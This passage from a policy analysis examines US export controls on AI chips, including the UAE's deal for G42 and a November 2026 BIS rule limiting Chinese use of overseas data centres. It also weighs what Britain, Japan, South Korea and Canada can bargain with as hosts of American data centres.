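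The risk may also have encouraged Washington to loosen the rules. Investors can tolerate slow licences for a very profitable project, but less easily if it also faces missile attacks, higher insurance and late deliveries. The Trump administration could not make the Gulf safe, so it removed the obstacle it controlled, slow licensing. Just Security says officials probably saw the change partly as a way to get stalled investments moving again. On this reading, the UAE got better terms as much because its projects were struggling as because Washington wanted to reward it.

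The concession was also easy for US officials to make, because lifting a licence requirement costs the US Treasury nothing and brings in sales for American companies. The main drawback is a greater chance that Chinese companies will get advanced chips, but that would happen later and be hard to trace to one decision. G42 and its partners carry most of the risk that a missile will hit the buildings.

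Washington evidently still cared about Chinese access to computing power, but was willing to trust the UAE more than before. Its concern about China may have eased somewhat, since Nvidia had begun selling H200 chips directly to Chinese customers with the government's approval, which made strict controls in Abu Dhabi harder to justify. But in November the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the large-scale remote supply of computing power to Chinese companies from data centres anywhere in the world. It also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerated evasion.

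That trust may not last if the war was the main reason for it, because Abu Dhabi gains less leverage from support it has already given than from support Washington still needs. G42's approval expires in April 2027. If the fighting has stopped by then, Abu Dhabi will have to bargain more with its money and with whatever share of G42 it is willing to sell.

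## Which of these conditions apply to allied hosts?

The limit on Chinese customers is the only Gulf condition that clearly also applies to Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. It took effect there on 19 November 2026, through a BIS rule that covers data centres in every country. Washington doesn't require ordinary buyers in these countries to get licences for AI chips or to sell themselves to American owners. It has pressed allies to drop Huawei and to invest in the United States, but mainly through sanctions and tariffs, without offering chips in return.

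| Gulf condition | Does it apply to the four allies? | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for AI chips | No, unless the buyer has a Chinese parent | Country Group A:5; BIS's rule on Chinese-headquartered buyers |
| Removal of Chinese equipment | Not as a condition for chips. Britain and Canada acted against Huawei in phone networks, Japan in government purchasing; South Korea has no ban | National decisions, under American pressure |
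| Security controls and reports to BIS | No general requirement, but operators must check who owns their customers | November 2026 rule |
| Limits on Chinese customers | Yes, above a set amount of computing power | November 2026 rule |
| Matching investment | Not for chips. Japan and South Korea pledged investment in return for lower tariffs | 2025 trade deals |
| American ownership | Not at home, but their companies miss out on an American exemption in five other countries | November 2026 rule |

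### What Country Group A:5 spares them

All four allies are in Country Group A:5 and in none of the D groups that trigger the chip licence. In the UAE, which joined A:5 in July 2026, only buyers that BIS has named can receive chips without a licence. In Britain or Japan, any buyer can do so unless it has a Chinese parent or falls under another specific ban. A new British cloud company can therefore order Nvidia chips without Washington's prior approval. Other semiconductor goods can still need a licence, which presumably explains the long waits exporters to close allies reported in 2025.

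For a year and a half, the allies' exemption depended partly on BIS choosing not to enforce its regulations. In January 2025 the Biden administration had added a worldwide licence requirement to those regulations, with exceptions for close allies. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements, but it left the text in place. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found that BIS had not sent Congress and the head of GAO the notices required for this non-enforcement policy, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm's note to clients in Japan. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, expected little practical effect because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule.

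BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, clarified for exporters that the May 2025 announcement had not freed Chinese companies to buy chips outside China. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China, wherever the company's data centre is. For example, a seller would need a licence to send advanced chips to a site that Alibaba owns in Tokyo, but not to a Japanese company's site there.

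BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using the chips they had "until further notice". Baker McKenzie points out that BIS did not define the term, and advised operators to recheck their obligations whenever they took on customers, added capacity or changed their services.

The November 2026 rule finally removed the worldwide licence requirement, which made the allies' exemption more secure. But according to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Canada therefore remains under American jurisdiction, even though nobody needed a licence to ship it. BIS used that jurisdiction to restrict who may rent the chip.

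Membership in Group A:5 also does not protect a country from orders aimed at particular companies, such as the June 2026 order under which allied users lost access to Anthropic's best models.

### The limit on Chinese customers

Until November 2026, a data centre in an allied country could generally rent American chips to Chinese companies. BIS concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reported ban on Chinese training at Microsoft's Emirati site was an exception, which Washington imposed as a licence condition.

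BIS had begun to narrow this freedom in May 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes a warning to foreign companies that train models for Chinese customers. BIS might put a company on the Entity List if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the company had broken no export rule.

The November rule is broader. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term. Its "SI semiconductors" are the same AI chips as before.

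The threshold of 12,000,000 units is low, equal to 200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would fit in three of its 72-chip racks, or about 758 of the older H200s. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think tank report, gives the GB300's speed as 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, or 60,000 units per chip (15,000 × 4). The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 15,832 units per chip (1,979 × 8).

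With 200 GB300s, a Chinese company could stay under the limit and still train a model that was impressive two years ago, but it could not keep up with the leading laboratories that way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 time to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. By IFP's figures, a GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H800 at 8 bits, so 200 of them could do the same training in roughly seven and a half months.

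The November rule allows small amounts of training, while the reported condition at Microsoft's Emirati site banned training on any scale. But the rule also covers running finished models, which the reported Emirati ban did not. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

Operators can't easily avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as a single system. The limit also applies after the chips arrive, when American control normally weakens. If a Korean operator bought chips for local customers and then rented more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, the operator would need a licence, even if it had taken no part in the original export.

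Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". These restrictions could be a heavier penalty than a fine for a data centre that has to keep buying newer chips.

### Enforcement by chip sellers

BIS relies on companies to apply most of this rule. Data centre operators and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, and sellers that get it wrong could be penalised. Some sellers have responded by refusing far more business than BIS prohibits. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that these sellers will not supply companies that rent out AI computing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese customers. Nvidia's own limit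 on such rentals had been half of a customer's chips. The report cites two unnamed people, so it is unclear how many sellers have done this. Still, a cloud company in Britain or Canada could lose its supply over a legal contract with a Chinese customer.

The rule may also help operators with no Chinese customers in allied countries. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia B300 chips, many meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, have gone up for sale, and that B300 rental prices fell by about 7 percent in a month.

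The same limit has not applied to data centres in the United States so far. Nanos, Patel and Sherman observe in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. This means Washington has asked foreign operators to give up large Chinese customers that American sites may still serve. The difference can be defended on security grounds, since American authorities can inspect a site in Texas more easily than one in Osaka, but it also sends business to the United States. Nanos and colleagues expect Congress to take up further legislation on remote access.

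### What happens to a country that tolerates evasion

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach China. None of the four allies is on the list, but BIS gave the Commerce Secretary the power to add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

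BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export status. It could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The announcement does not exempt allies. A downgrade would be legally simple, since BIS raised the UAE's status by amending a table without public comment and could lower another country's status the same way.

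A lower status can hurt a host country quickly, as it did in Southeast Asia within about two weeks of the rule taking effect. According to Nanos and colleagues, the Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects.

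Washington had some reason to single out these countries. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China, because many of the servers pass through other countries. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers traded through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that suggests AI servers. The figures also include ordinary servers, so they can't show how many AI chips China received. The four allies probably have little to fear unless similar evidence turns up about them.

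Foreign governments may find it hard to know whom to lobby. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force, whereas G42 negotiated over its conditions before accepting them.

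### Dropping Huawei

The allies' main decisions about Huawei concerned phone networks and came years before the AI deals. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. That May, Washington cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its products. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and required existing equipment to be removed by 2027. Ministers expected this to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

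Canada announced a similar ban in May 2022 and offered phone companies no compensation. Japan adopted purchasing rules in 2018 that kept Huawei out of government contracts without naming it. South Korea never imposed a ban, and one of its three mobile operators, LG Uplus, built part of its 5G network with Huawei equipment.

As with G42, American pressure made Huawei equipment a worse choice for British buyers, who then paid to remove it. But G42 got Microsoft's money and a better chance of buying chips, while Britain got no comparable deal in return. South Korea's favoured export status shows that a country can qualify for Group A:5 with Huawei equipment still in its phone networks. Washington set a stricter test for G42, which wanted to put advanced chips in its own data centres.

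The American position on Huawei's AI chips applies to everyone. *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (Snyder, 2025) reports that on 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. Within days BIS updated its press release to warn of the risks of using such chips, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes. The softer wording still gives data centre operators in Seoul or Toronto good reason to avoid the chips, and most operators lose little by doing so because they would rather have Nvidia's anyway.

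### Investment and the draft of early 2026

In early 2026 the press reported a draft rule that would have extended part of the Emirati bargain to other countries by tying large chip exports to security assurances or investment in the United States. Later that year, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described plans for a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that officials might share with industry as soon as September. The November rule fits that description. It restricts Chinese customers, but BIS's summary mentions no investment requirement and no assurances from host governments. No rule like the early draft had taken effect by early December.

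The administration may have dropped the investment idea or kept it for later. It doesn't need a published formula to ask for money, since the Commerce Department obtained Emirati investment plans by holding back individual licences. It cannot use that method on most buyers in allied countries, because they don't need licences.

Washington has instead used tariffs to obtain investment pledges from allies. In 2025 Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea pledged $350 billion, and in return Washington lowered the tariffs it had imposed or threatened. Britain and Canada made no comparable pledge that year. Japan and South Korea wanted tariff relief for their exporters, such as carmakers, so the pledges are weak evidence of what either country would offer for AI chips.

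### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

Two voluntary American initiatives invite partners to cooperate on AI. President Trump ordered one of them, the American AI Exports Program, in July 2025. It asks groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans and diplomacy. Each proposal must name its target countries, explain who would own and operate the data centres, and comply with American export controls. A host that accepts a package commits to American suppliers, but an ally can ignore the programme and still buy the chips.

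Pax Silica is a State Department framework, launched in December 2025, for cooperation on AI, critical minerals and supply chains. Its declaration, which is not legally binding, asks members to make their supply chains more secure and to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from countries of concern. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea and Britain, but not Canada. The UAE also takes part, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

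Joining Pax Silica has not guaranteed better access to chips. Singapore was another of the first signatories, yet BIS imposed a licence requirement on it less than a year later. The UAE joined and won an upgrade, but BIS based that on the UAE's close military and commercial ties with the United States and its commitment to export controls. Membership may be useful to an ally in other ways, but it offers little protection against a change in export rules.

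### Which conditions could spread

The limit on Chinese customers has spread furthest because Washington can impose it through the chip itself, without a deal with the host. The warning against Huawei's AI chips works in much the same way. The other Gulf conditions depend on a licence that a particular buyer needs. BIS had no similar opportunity to demand a British operator's usage records or set a date by which a Japanese operator must become American.

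The condition on American ownership partly applies to allied hosts. In the five countries added in November, companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. Companies from allied countries still need a licence, so a Japanese company building a data centre in Malaysia has to wait for one when Microsoft would not. The Biden administration's abandoned rule would have let companies from close allies apply for the same worldwide approval as American ones. Allied governments have lost that equal treatment, though mainly for projects outside their own borders.

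If the Commerce Secretary added an ally to the list of five, the same preference would apply there. American cloud companies could keep importing chips, but local companies would have to apply, and Washington could make each approval conditional on security reports or investment, as it did in the UAE. BIS would first have to find a serious risk of diversion, and it has not suggested that any of the four allies presents one.

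## What could Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada bargain with?

South Korea has the strongest asset, because its factories make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Japan makes chip materials and equipment that are also very hard to replace, but using them as a threat would hurt Japan's own companies and allies. Canada has land and electricity, though less spare electricity than its size suggests, and it sells most of its exports to the United States. Britain has customers and researchers, but its electricity is expensive and its grid connections are slow. In 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft each backed away from a flagship British project.

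None of the four needs Washington's permission to buy AI chips, so Washington can't make them wait for licences as it did with G42. They negotiate with American companies over where to build and on what terms, and with Washington mostly over tariffs. In each case, their leverage depends on what each side would lose if the host refused and how fast the American side could build elsewhere.

### Britain

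In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States agreed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, according to the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*. Google promised £5 billion over two years, and the cloud company CoreWeave promised £1.5 billion. Nvidia planned to place 120,000 chips in Britain with local partners.

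Microsoft's promise of $30 billion (£22 billion) made up most of the total. But Microsoft (2025) said that only half of it was capital spending and that the rest would support its operations in Britain, including its 6,000 employees there. Some of the government's own figures were even less firm. The government had said that a new AI Growth Zone in the North East, an area with priority for grid connections, could attract up to £20 billion, but no company had committed that money. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that a freedom of information request revealed the figure to be an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply.

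The government's announcement lists chips, jobs and sums of money, but it mentions no computing time reserved for public bodies and no penalty for a company that pulled out. Two of the best-known projects soon ran into trouble.

Under the Stargate UK project, Nscale, a British data centre company backed by Nvidia, was to supply OpenAI with 8,000 chips in north-east England, rising to as many as 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Even the larger number is below the 35,000 chips in G42's first licence. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI's complaint about regulation was mainly about copyright, which affects what AI companies can use to train their models.

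PE Media Network, an energy publication, suggests that OpenAI may have paused Stargate UK to win regulatory concessions, though it has no doubt that energy costs were a factor. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties were behind the pause. OpenAI's behaviour in Norway supports Computer Weekly's view. OpenAI had been in talks about a site in Narvik, in the north of the country, where hydropower is cheap, but never concluded a deal. Microsoft rented the capacity instead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before a stock market listing, so British conditions were probably only part of the reason for the pause. Still, by blaming them, OpenAI told the government which rules it would like changed, at little risk to itself.

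The other project was a £2 billion data centre at Loughton, Essex. Nscale was to build it and Microsoft was to rent its computing power. The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* gives its planned size as 23,040 GB300 chips and 50 megawatts, with room to grow to 90. The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* reported that the site had planning permission and a grid agreement but would not get power in time. Nscale learned that it would not be connected until the 2030s. In October 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

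Microsoft had many other places to build. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reports that Microsoft and Nscale are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, under agreements worth $44 billion. One site in Texas was to hold about 104,000 GB300 chips, more than four times as many as Loughton, and to open within a year of its announcement (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025)). The two companies also plan to install chips in West Virginia from late 2027. A press release carried by AAP says the power supply there could grow to more than eight gigawatts, which is more than the British government wants for AI data centres in the whole country by 2030.

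Nscale was building Loughton, so Microsoft could leave without abandoning a building of its own. A dispute with Microsoft would have been very risky for Nscale, which lost $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 and needs Microsoft's other contracts. As with G42's campus, a company from the host country had taken on much of the risk.

High electricity prices further weaken Britain's bargaining position. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States (cited in Clark, 2026, *Data centres*, House of Commons Library briefing). A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If the American price is $70 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $61 million in the United States and $245 million in Britain. If the site's 35,000 chips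 cost $50,000 each and last five years, they cost $350 million a year, and the extra $184 million for electricity would equal about half of that.

Some customers will pay more to have their data processed in Britain. Companies have less reason to pay more to train models there. National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* reports that ministers have acknowledged Britain is unlikely to become a leading location for the largest training sites.

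The agreement between the governments stalled almost immediately for other reasons, including disputes over American farm products, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The tax takes 2 percent of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. Talks restarted in early 2026. In August, after Washington threatened 100 percent tariffs, Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Britain was still collecting it in late October. Washington used access to the American market as leverage, and there is little sign that it used the data centres in the same way.

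Britain can bargain with places in the queue for grid connections, which American companies badly want. In October 2026 it began to ask for something in return. In HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), the government promises to help "strategic" data centres that pass tests, including investing in the local area and contributing to British AI hardware. The government can reserve grid connections for these sites or help transfer other projects' connections to them. In exchange, the sites should provide secure computing for the National Health Service and other public services, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). They should also join government exercises on which services to put first in an emergency.

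This is a better bargain than the one Britain announced in 2025, at least on paper. But the government has not yet defined "strategic", and a company that misses a test faces no stated penalty beyond losing the help.

Many companies have applied to connect data centres to Britain's grid. Contracts for new grid connections of all kinds rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and data centres accounted for at least 80 of those gigawatts. Many of these projects are speculative. To discourage them, Ofgem, the energy regulator, has proposed a refundable fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt. Loughton would have paid £21 million to £64 million for its 90 megawatts. If even a tenth of the 80 gigawatts is serious, Britain could meet its target of 6 gigawatts by 2030 and still turn some companies away.

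However, the target weakens Britain's bargaining position. The country has about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds, so the government needs roughly another gigawatt a year, and companies know it is in a hurry. Koopman (2026) reports in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that projects are also stalling in planning.

Britain's other assets are difficult to use. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips contain designs from Arm, which is based in Cambridge, but SoftBank of Japan owns most of Arm. The Treasury calls Britain the third-largest AI market in the world, and losing it would hurt American companies. But refusing their services would deprive British users of the best models, so a threat to refuse them would be hard to believe. Britain can more plausibly bargain over which companies win public contracts.

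### Canada

American cloud companies already own and run large operations in Canada. In December 2025 Microsoft put its Canadian spending at C$19 billion between 2023 and 2027, and Amazon has announced plans to spend up to C$24.8 billion by 2037. Microsoft also promised to contest government demands for Canadian customers' data where it had legal grounds. That gives customers some protection, but as an American company Microsoft would still have to obey American courts if it lost.

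Canada's main attraction is electricity. Dams generate about 60 percent of its power, and it normally exports power to the United States. It also has cold weather and land. But the provinces control electricity, and the largest have been rationing it. Quebec has required government approval for new connections of 5 megawatts or more since 2023. British Columbia decided in 2025 to offer AI and other data centres 400 megawatts every two years. Alberta's grid operator set a temporary limit of 1,200 megawatts for large new projects through 2028, when developers had asked for more than ten times as much. British Columbia's first round and Alberta's limit total 1,600 megawatts, only 1.6 times the 1 gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE.

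This scarcity helps the provinces choose among developers, but it also limits how much Canada can offer Washington. A company that wants several gigawatts quickly would probably have to build its own gas-fired power plant, which it can also do in Texas. If Canada refused, American companies could build most of the capacity at home, though they would lose some clean power and have to serve Canadian customers from across the border.

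In March 2025 Ontario tried to use electricity as leverage against President Trump's tariffs by adding a 25 percent surcharge to the power it sold to three American states. Trump threatened to double the planned tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge a day after imposing it. The three states could have bought more power elsewhere, but Canada's steel mills had no comparable market nearby.

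Canada gave up its digital services tax before it had secured anything lasting in return, rather as G42 removed Huawei equipment before it had chip licences. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025, and Canada dropped it two days later to restart them. On 1 August he still raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement to 35 percent, and in October he ended the talks again over a television advertisement. Britain, which depends far less on American buyers, kept its own digital services tax for longer.

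Canada has also tried to build an alternative with public money. Its C$2 billion computing programme, announced in 2024, sets aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to encourage private data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time. The total is about a tenth of Microsoft's C$19 billion. American companies are also hard to keep out of such a programme. In its first big award, Ottawa gave C$240 million to Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to buy computing power from a new Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company.

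The UAE offers Canada another source of capital. In November 2025 it said it would invest C$70 billion there, in sectors including energy and AI, and the two governments signed an investment protection agreement. Like the UAE's American pledge, this is a headline total and deserves the same caution. Still, the two countries' needs fit well. The UAE has money, but its site is within range of Iranian missiles. Canada has safer sites, and buyers there have unrestricted access to chips unless they have a Chinese parent company. If G42 lost its exemption in April 2027, it could presumably still equip a data centre in Canada. Emirati money would make Canada less dependent on American investors, but it would still depend on American chips.

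### Japan

In 2024 Amazon announced plans to spend ¥2.26 trillion (about $15 billion) on cloud computing in Japan by 2027. Oracle followed with more than $8 billion over ten years, and Microsoft with $2.9 billion over two years. All three companies run these services themselves. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, planned a 150-megawatt data centre in a former Sharp display factory near Osaka, partly for its work with OpenAI.

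Japan's government has used subsidies to preserve some domestic computing capacity. In 2024 it offered Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, up to ¥50.1 billion to buy AI computing equipment. The chips are American, but Sakura controls them, so the government would have somewhere to run essential services if an American operator withdrew.

Japan would lose more than the American companies if it turned their data centres away. The companies could serve many Japanese customers from other countries in the region, though the service would be somewhat slower and less appealing to banks and ministries. Japan imports most of its fuel, so it cannot offer them cheap electricity.

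Japan's stronger asset is its supply of chipmaking materials and equipment. Japanese companies make around half of the world's chip materials and about a third of its chipmaking equipment. They supply nearly all the light-sensitive coating used to print the finest circuits, and Tokyo Electron makes almost all the machines that apply it. TSMC could not make Nvidia's processors for long without these products. Replacing them would take years, because chipmakers have to test new chemicals thoroughly before using them in production.

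Japan tried something similar on a smaller scale in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean factories kept running. South Korea found other sources for some of the materials, especially hydrogen fluoride, and Japanese suppliers lost business. Tokyo eased the controls in 2023, after relations had improved. A threat against the United States would be even less attractive, because it would also harm Taiwan and South Korea and antagonise the country that guarantees Japan's defence.

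The asset is more useful when Washington makes repeated requests. In 2023, after American lobbying, Japan put 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment under export controls, which limited what China could buy. Washington needs Tokyo to maintain those controls and will probably want more. Japan can ask for something in return each time, without threatening to cut off TSMC.

Japan already pledged $550 billion in investment in 2025 in return for lower tariffs, on terms that look worse than the UAE's. Under a September 2025 memorandum, the American president chooses the projects and Japan has 45 business days to provide the funds. If Japan refuses, Washington can raise tariffs. The two countries split the cash the projects generate equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, after which the United States takes 90 percent. Emirati funds, by contrast, can own what they buy and keep the profits.

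Some of that money will also make foreign hosts less necessary. One of the first projects, announced in February 2026, was a gas-fired power plant in Ohio, to be run by a SoftBank subsidiary. Its planned capacity is 9.2 gigawatts, almost twice the power of the whole Abu Dhabi campus. If such plants get built, American companies will find it easier to build data centres at home, and hosts everywhere, including Japan, will have less to bargain with.

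SoftBank had invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2025 and is a leading partner in OpenAI's American data centres. This gives it influence over where OpenAI builds, but its interests differ from Japan's because it can earn money from a good site in the United States as easily as from one in Japan.

### South Korea

SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. A new memory factory takes years to build, so Micron could not replace their output soon.

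OpenAI's preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK, signed in October 2025, show that it wanted the companies' memory chips much more than data centre sites in South Korea. The companies said that OpenAI's demand could reach 900,000 memory wafers a month, which analysts estimated at about 40 percent of world production. The agreements also included plans for two data centres in South Korea, each with a reported initial capacity of only 20 megawatts.

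Those data centres have made little progress. OpenAI's head in Korea, Kim Kyung-hoon, said in September 2026 that the project was taking longer than expected because OpenAI now needed a somewhat different data centre from the one it had imagined a year earlier (안, *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'*, 2026). That month OpenAI signed up as the main customer for two sites in Malaysia, which the Australian company Firmus will equip (ServerNews, *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии*, 2026). Two months later, Washington imposed a chip licence requirement on Malaysia. If Firmus owns the chips, the requirement could delay that project and make Korea more attractive again.

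OpenAI's Sam Altman returned to Seoul in early November looking for memory chips and billions of dollars (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*). Samsung and SK could ask him to rent a large Korean data centre as part of a supply contract. There is no public evidence that they have done so, and the data centres had still not been built after a year of memory talks. The companies may prefer to bargain for higher prices and longer contracts, which benefit their shareholders more directly than a data centre in a Korean province. The government has influence over Samsung and SK but doesn't decide what they sell.

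In October 2025 Nvidia made a much larger promise, to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, including 60,000 to the internet company Naver and 50,000 each to the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai. That is more than seven times as many as G42's first licence allowed, and the Korean buyers did not have to break with Huawei or accept American owners to get them. If all the chips were GB300s, they would need roughly 500 to 750 megawatts of power.

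The buyers have to pay for the chips, so Nvidia essentially promised them a place in the queue, which is valuable when chips are scarce. Korea's larger number may owe as much to rich industrial companies that wanted chips for factories and robots as to Nvidia's need for HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung. Britain makes no HBM, yet Nvidia had announced 120,000 chips for it six weeks before its promise to Korea.

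Korean companies are also building their own data centres:

- SK Telecom is building a site in Ulsan with Amazon, due to open in the second half of 2027. SK's chairman said the planned expansion was nearing 900 megawatts, according to Lee (2026), in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*.
- The energy and construction group GS has started a 1.2-gigawatt site in Donghae, the first of that size to enter construction in the country, according to Telecompaper's *GS begins construction of 1.2 GW AI data centre in South Korea*. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the first 100 megawatts are due in 2028 and that GS has named neither its tenants nor its power supply.
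- Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT company, is building a 60-megawatt site in Gumi for Samsung companies and outside customers, as Nam (2026), in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*, reports.

The Gumi site gives Korea the most independence, because Samsung companies will use it whatever American tenants decide. GS is more exposed, because an American tenant could demand a low rent if GS finishes its buildings before it finds customers. Washington could similarly make G42 wait once construction had begun.

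If Seoul refused to host American data centres, OpenAI and Amazon would lose little beyond convenient sites for serving Korean customers. Halting sales of high-bandwidth memory would do more damage, because production of Nvidia's chips would fall sharply within months. But Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their most profitable business, and Washington could retaliate against them. Both companies use American chipmaking tools and need American permission to bring new ones into their factories in China. Washington now grants that permission a year at a time, which gives it a chance to make demands every year.

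Korea won one notable concession on its $350 billion investment pledge. Washington agreed to limit the cash portion, $200 billion in all, to $20 billion a year after Korea argued that faster payments would destabilise its currency. Korea's inability to pay faster helped it win the limit at least as much as its memory chips did, because a financial crisis there would also have hurt American interests.

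### Does hosting give middle powers leverage?

The British Treasury argues that countries able to host and power data centres will secure their "sovereignty" and help shape the future of AI. It adds that domestic capacity would give Britain more options if the world ran short of computing power. Brookings instead argues that host countries have leverage because it would be expensive for American companies to move.

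Others think that American data centres make a host more dependent. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that courting American technology companies could endanger Britain's power to regulate them. Tech Policy Press' *'Tech Prosperity Deal' Binds UK to US AI Dominance Strategy* goes further, presenting the 2025 agreement as part of an American plan to dominate AI. Kirkwood asks whether Britain will trade away its digital rules for closer ties whose benefits are unclear.

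So far the British evidence fits neither side well. Brookings' argument requires data centres that companies already depend on, but Loughton and Stargate UK never opened, so the cost of moving gave Britain no leverage. The critics' fear has come true only in part. OpenAI did cite British regulation when it paused Stargate UK, but Washington pressed Britain on the digital services tax through tariffs, and had applied similar pressure in 2020, years before the data centre deals.

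The Treasury's hope of secure local access to AI models is harder to defend. A data centre in Essex would have made no difference when Anthropic switched off its best models in June 2026. Local chips help in such a crisis only if the host country can run other models on them. It would need a model that no foreign company can switch off, and either a local operator or a contract that guarantees it computing time.

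South Korea is closest to having all of these. Korean companies own many of the country's chips, and the government is paying to develop domestic models. Kim of OpenAI publicly welcomed that policy and said he expected OpenAI's models to run on Korean companies' clouds one day. An American company is more likely to accept a local operator where local companies can already compete with it.

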